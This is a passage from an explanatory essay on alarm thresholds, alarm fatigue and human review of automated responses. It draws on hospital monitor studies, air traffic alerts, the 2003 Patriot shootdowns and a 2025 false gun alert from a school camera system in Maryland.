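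In the parcel example, the operator could announce that the machine will destroy slightly more than one in three parcels that raise an alarm. If senders believed this, they would never benefit from sending a dangerous parcel. Every alarm would then be false, and the machine would destroy about one harmless parcel in 300, for an average loss of 0.13 units per parcel screened. Without the announcement, the average loss in equilibrium is 0.47 units, so the announced policy is better even though it destroys only harmless parcels.

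An operator who promises to destroy every parcel that sets off an alarm would be tempted to stop if the parcels were all harmless, and senders would then return. An autonomous responder can make the promise more credible because it applies the same policy at every alarm. But the promise deters only opponents who want to avoid the response, and it would help anyone who wanted harmless parcels destroyed.

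A credible policy can be more lenient in some cases. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a defender who commits in advance retaliates more often after the strongest evidence but no longer retaliates after moderate evidence. Once the policy deters most attacks, moderate evidence is more likely to be a false alarm.

Publishing the rules also gives people fair notice. Customers who know the limit on login attempts can avoid being locked out by accident, and someone who has been blocked can argue that the block violated the published rule. Fair notice is especially important when the response is hard to undo and happens too fast for the person to explain first.

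Whether to publish the exact threshold depends on how much harm an opponent can do while staying below it. A limit on password guesses is safe to publish if guessing at the permitted rate would take centuries. A bank that announced it would examine only transfers above a certain amount would invite thieves to make many smaller ones. It could instead publish what kinds of behaviour may lead to a block, how long the block lasts and how to appeal. It could also examine some smaller transfers at random.

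Publishing an exact threshold also shows a provocateur how much evidence to fake. Operators should therefore be more reluctant to publish one when the system cannot verify who is responsible for the behaviour that crosses it.

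## Alarm fatigue and the human check

A common safeguard against false alarms is to have a person check each alarm before the system acts. That person may notice that a sensor is loose or a parcel is harmless, and stop the response. But people who have checked hundreds of false alarms may stop looking closely, and people with only a minute to decide may do whatever the machine recommends. Hospital staff have long learned to ignore some alarms, and American air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft after trusting false ones.

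### Hospital alarms that need no action

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, blood oxygen or another reading leaves a set range. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites estimates that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms need no action. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 85% to 99% from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals.

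These figures count alarms that Ferreira and colleagues describe as "nonactionable or clinically irrelevant", not only false ones. That description can cover several situations. An electrode may have come loose and given a wrong reading. The reading may be right but the change too brief to treat, such as a dip in blood oxygen that lasts a few seconds. Or the patient may be seriously ill, with a nurse already at the bedside. Studies that count different situations will produce different percentages from the same alarms.

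*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers every monitor alarm from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. There were 396,011 alarms, with one every 30 seconds in the two busier departments. About 86% were technical alarms, which sound when the monitor cannot get a reading, usually because of a sensor. The rest reported abnormal vital signs, including 5,114 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, or roughly one for every four patient visits. Far fewer emergency patients are likely to have this rhythm. Some patients probably set off many of these alarms, and most were probably false, though the researchers could not check.

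### Whether people stop responding

Hospital researchers often write that frequent false alarms make nurses respond slowly or not at all. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and reached this conclusion largely from nurses' own reports. In one study, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These reports do not measure how much longer patients wait for help.

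Some accidents show that people can ignore a true alarm. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) describes a heart patient who died at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010 after their heart slowed and stopped over 20 minutes. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the warnings on the hallway signs. In 2012, guards at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee ignored an alarm set off by three intruders because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. However, investigators study disasters and seldom examine the many alarms that staff answered in time.

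Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff took to confirm each alarm by pressing a button. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. The high-severity median rose by only one second for every 128 extra alarms of any kind in an hour, though this estimate is imprecise and the true number could be anywhere from 67 to 1,000. The low-severity median rose by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour.

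Technical alarms rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. If response time rises linearly with the number of alarms, those 250 extra alarms an hour would delay the response to a high-severity alarm by about two seconds and to a low-severity alarm by about 52 seconds. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the alarms that mattered most. The equipment explains part of the difference, since a high-severity alarm keeps sounding until someone confirms it at the bedside, while the others stop if the reading returns to normal.

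The Swedish result is good evidence that noisy hours do little to slow the response to severe alarms. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the researchers compared noisy and quiet hours among staff who had all heard thousands of unnecessary alarms. A nurse who lost faith in the monitors years ago might respond equally slowly in both. Pressing the button also doesn't prove that anyone assessed the patient. One nurse told the researchers that after so many alarms over nothing, "you think it is nothing when the alarm goes off".

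Air traffic controllers show fewer signs of the cry-wolf effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned American controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded later. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar, and they had often changed a flight's path before the alert sounded.

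About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, and researchers disagree about whether this makes people less likely to respond to real ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states, the share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Casualties are a better measure of how people respond than their own accounts. But places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may have both more false warnings and less notice of real ones, which could raise deaths even if everyone trusted the warnings.

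### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Ignoring an alarm is sometimes the right decision. In the first of four laboratory experiments, Manzey and colleagues asked 56 students to do arithmetic while monitoring a simulated chemical plant for faulty products. A correct decision about a product earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the action threshold under the cost rule was 50%. The students could not check whether an alarm was correct.

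By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms had a precision of 10% answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms had a precision of 70% or 90% answered nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Ignoring the alarms was the best available policy when precision was below 50%, and it left more time for the arithmetic.

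Another 16 students answered some alarms and ignored others, although they could not tell which were true. When 30% of the alarms were true, they answered 47% on average. Someone who answers that share at random will make the right decision about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores every alarm.

In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. Participants still checked alarms when the third experiment made checking harder, though their workload from other tasks affected how they responded. The option to check may also explain why air traffic controllers coped so well with false alerts.

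The guards at Y-12 had less excuse for not checking. They were right that any one alarm was probably false, but going to look took little effort compared with the harm of letting an intruder reach a uranium store. Checking would have been justified even if well under 1% of alarms were real.

### A threshold that allows for lost trust

Each false alert can weaken the response to later ones. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) included this effect in a model for choosing a warning threshold. The model accounts for the quality of the signals, how people respond given their memory of past alerts, and how much good they can do in the time the warning gives them.

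*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell) uses a smoke detector to illustrate the tradeoff. The density of smoke in a room varies over time, and the alarm sounds when the density passes a set level. People may switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, but one that is not sensitive enough sounds too late for them to act. The best setting accounts for both how many people will respond and how much time they will have.

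A small addition to the cost rule shows why lost trust usually raises the threshold. At C ÷ (C + L), a warning does as much harm as good on average, so any further harm from a false alert makes it a bad choice. If k is the future loss from people's weaker response after a false alert, the rule becomes

p > (C + k) ÷ (C + k + L)

With C at 1 and L at 9, the single-case threshold is 10%. If one false alert makes people ten percentage points less likely to respond to each of the next two real threats, k is 2 × 0.1 × 9, or 1.8, and the threshold rises to about 24%.

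Paté-Cornell points out that missed threats also damage trust. If a missed threat causes a further loss of 3 units because people stop relying on the system, the best threshold falls from 24% to 19%. The further loss would have to exceed 16 units for the best threshold to fall below 10%.

k is hard to estimate. Evidence from air traffic control suggests it may be close to zero for professionals who can check an alert themselves. It is probably larger for people who have to act on the alarm alone, as the students did in the first plant experiment. A designer who assumes a large k without evidence will raise the threshold to protect trust that may not have been in danger, and will miss real threats as a result.

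### Clearer alarms and fewer of them

A detector that calculates a probability but sounds the same tone for every alarm discards information its reviewers could use. For example, a reviewer may get 100 alarms in a shift, 20 of them real, and have time to check 40. If the alarms all sound alike, the reviewer will find 8 real ones on average. If the detector instead marks 25 alarms as "likely", including 15 of the real ones, the reviewer can check all of those and 15 of the others, and will find about 16 real ones, twice as many, with no change in the detector's accuracy.

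Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) found in a laboratory study that people with graded alarms trusted them more than people with yes-or-no alarms did, followed them more often, and performed better both in responding to alarms and in their other work. A designer still has to watch what happens to the lowest grade, since four of the 20 real threats in the example get no check. The levels on a hospital monitor, by contrast, rank how dangerous the reading would be if it were true, so a high-severity alarm can still be very unlikely to be real.

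Hospitals have mostly tried to reduce the number of alarms, with mixed results. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025. In one, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43%, but in another, the total number of alarms rose after nurses set limits for individual patients. A meta-analysis cited in the review found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. Few studies measured what happened to patients, so it is unclear whether wards with fewer alarms are safer.

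Topçu and colleagues tried to improve nurses' responses to alarms instead. They placed a laminated checklist under each monitor in one intensive care unit in Istanbul and compared its 62 nurses with 53 in three other units. After 15 days, response times in the unit with the checklist had fallen by 15% to 23%, depending on the type of alarm. The nurses knew researchers were watching, and the units were not randomly assigned. The comparison units had no critical alarms, so there is no comparison for the fall from 13 to 10 seconds in response times to those alarms. For medium-priority alarms, the comparison group's average was 56.5 seconds both before and after, with an identical spread, which is surprising for two separate days of observation.

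Given the large number of technical alarms in Sweden, fixing their causes may be a better place to start than widening the limits on monitors. Wider limits reduce unnecessary alarms but can delay the discovery of a patient who is getting worse. Replacing a worn electrode removes false alarms and makes the monitor more likely to detect a real emergency.

### Approval or veto

A human check can require approval, so that the system acts only if a person agrees, or allow a veto, so that the system acts unless a person stops it. Both produce the same result if the person always decides correctly and in time, but they differ when the person is asleep, overwhelmed or undecided.

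If nobody answers an alarm, the machine does nothing under approval but acts under veto. By the ordinary cost rule, approval is therefore better when the precision of the unanswered alarms is below C ÷ (C + L), and veto is better when it is above. For the parcel machine without a store, the threshold is 0.30. If half of the unanswered alarms are real, a veto does less harm, but if one in five is real, the machine should wait for approval.

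Silence can also be informative, as when a patient does not cancel a wearable defibrillator's shock because they have fainted, but if a guard has 50 other alarms to check, their failure to respond is not evidence about the threat.

Requiring human approval delays the response even when the alarm is right, and a veto works only if the countdown is long enough for the reviewer to understand the case. If a missile will land in 20 seconds and a reviewer needs 30, a system that waits for approval will never fire in time and one that fires unless vetoed will always fire, so it would be misleading to call either arrangement human control.

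### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few harmless objects could be mistaken for targets. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which were too fast for manual control, and the Army came to trust it.

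The first shootdown of the 2003 Iraq invasion killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, apparently heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired on the aircraft.

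Several checks that could have revealed the mistake were missing. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered Patriot's coded signal, had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor view of the surrounding traffic. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering weapons from around the world and not only those Iraq had.

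The British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits too long to fire on a real anti-radiation missile may be killed, and Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators described the crew as fully trained, though not in recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained and reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

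Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. As an improvised form of approval, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

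American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a precision of 82%. That would be excellent for a hospital monitor, but the Army considered the number of these shootdowns unacceptable and asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate.

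Hawley found that crews suffered from automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on an automated system's recommendations. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training consisted mostly of routine drills and did not include this information. Hawley also argues that people are very poor at monitoring a system that almost never requires intervention. The general who requested the investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that under these conditions, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

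This is a case study by someone who had warned the Army about the problem in 1992, and it does not compare crews under different forms of control. But the details of the two shootdowns support its argument well. In both cases, the people involved had no separate source of information that could have contradicted the display in time.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the second case because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the officer had acted as the Army trained its crews to. The Air Force then required its own approval for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Approval often took too long to stop ballistic missiles, and in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The stricter rule was never tested because no more missiles came.

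### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, an AI system wrongly reported a gun outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. Staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from school security cameras for objects that look like firearms.

The school district's account is in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025).

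| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student who had been eating a bag of Doritos. Matthews (2026, *What is Omnilalert?*) reports that Allen and three other teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026, alleging that officers made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. Matthews also writes that Omnilert's staff review alerts before passing them to schools, so this alert should have gone through two human checks. Omnilert's reviewers evidently missed the error, which was caught at the second check.

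According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which could make a user overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general could not confirm the district's claim that it had trained its administrators, because the district produced no attendance records.

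Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The district says it sent alerts to other staff only for their awareness, but any of them could call the police. Adding a reviewer makes a false response less likely if every reviewer has to agree, but more likely if any one of them can start the response. If each of 15 people independently had a 2% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, the chance that at least one would act is about 26%. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts.

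The report that reached the officers also omitted the alert's history. Fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required police, and reviewers had already rejected this one. By the time officers set out, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like a witness's account. An officer who knew where it came from would have had good reason to approach more cautiously.

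Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's call, so there was time to stop the response. The cancellation could have done so if it had been designed to block the response, for example by appearing on the police dispatcher's screen. Similarly, the students' lawyers want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*.

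The inspector general found no bias in the software, because it analyses objects and movement and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part. A system that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if its cameras capture darker skin less clearly. Checking for this would require comparing the false alarm rates for different groups of students.

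### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer is in effect a second detector, and the formula for combining sensors applies:

odds after approval = odds after the alarm × (share of real alarms approved ÷ share of false alarms approved)

If 10% of alarms are real, and a reviewer approves 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, 33% of the approved alarms will be real. If a tired reviewer approves 98% of the real alarms and 90% of the false ones, only about 11% of the approved alarms will be real, compared with 10% without review. The organisation still has to wait for the full review, and it can blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

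How often a reviewer approves a false alarm depends largely on what other evidence they can see. Stanislav Petrov could compare the Soviet satellite warning with ground radar and with his own expectations about an American attack. The school officials in Baltimore County looked at the image and recognised the mistake. The Patriot crews had little beyond the classification on their screens, so their agreement added almost no new evidence. A reviewer also needs time to use the extra evidence and the authority to stop the action, not just comment on it.

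Organisations can measure how often a reviewer approves false alarms by mixing known ones into the reviewer's ordinary work. Fifty of these tests are enough to distinguish someone who approves 20% of false alarms from someone who approves 90%. The tests should include unfamiliar cases, since Hawley reports that Patriot crews still made similar mistakes in later exercises when events departed from the script. If reviewers approve nearly everything, designers should set the action threshold as though nobody were checking.
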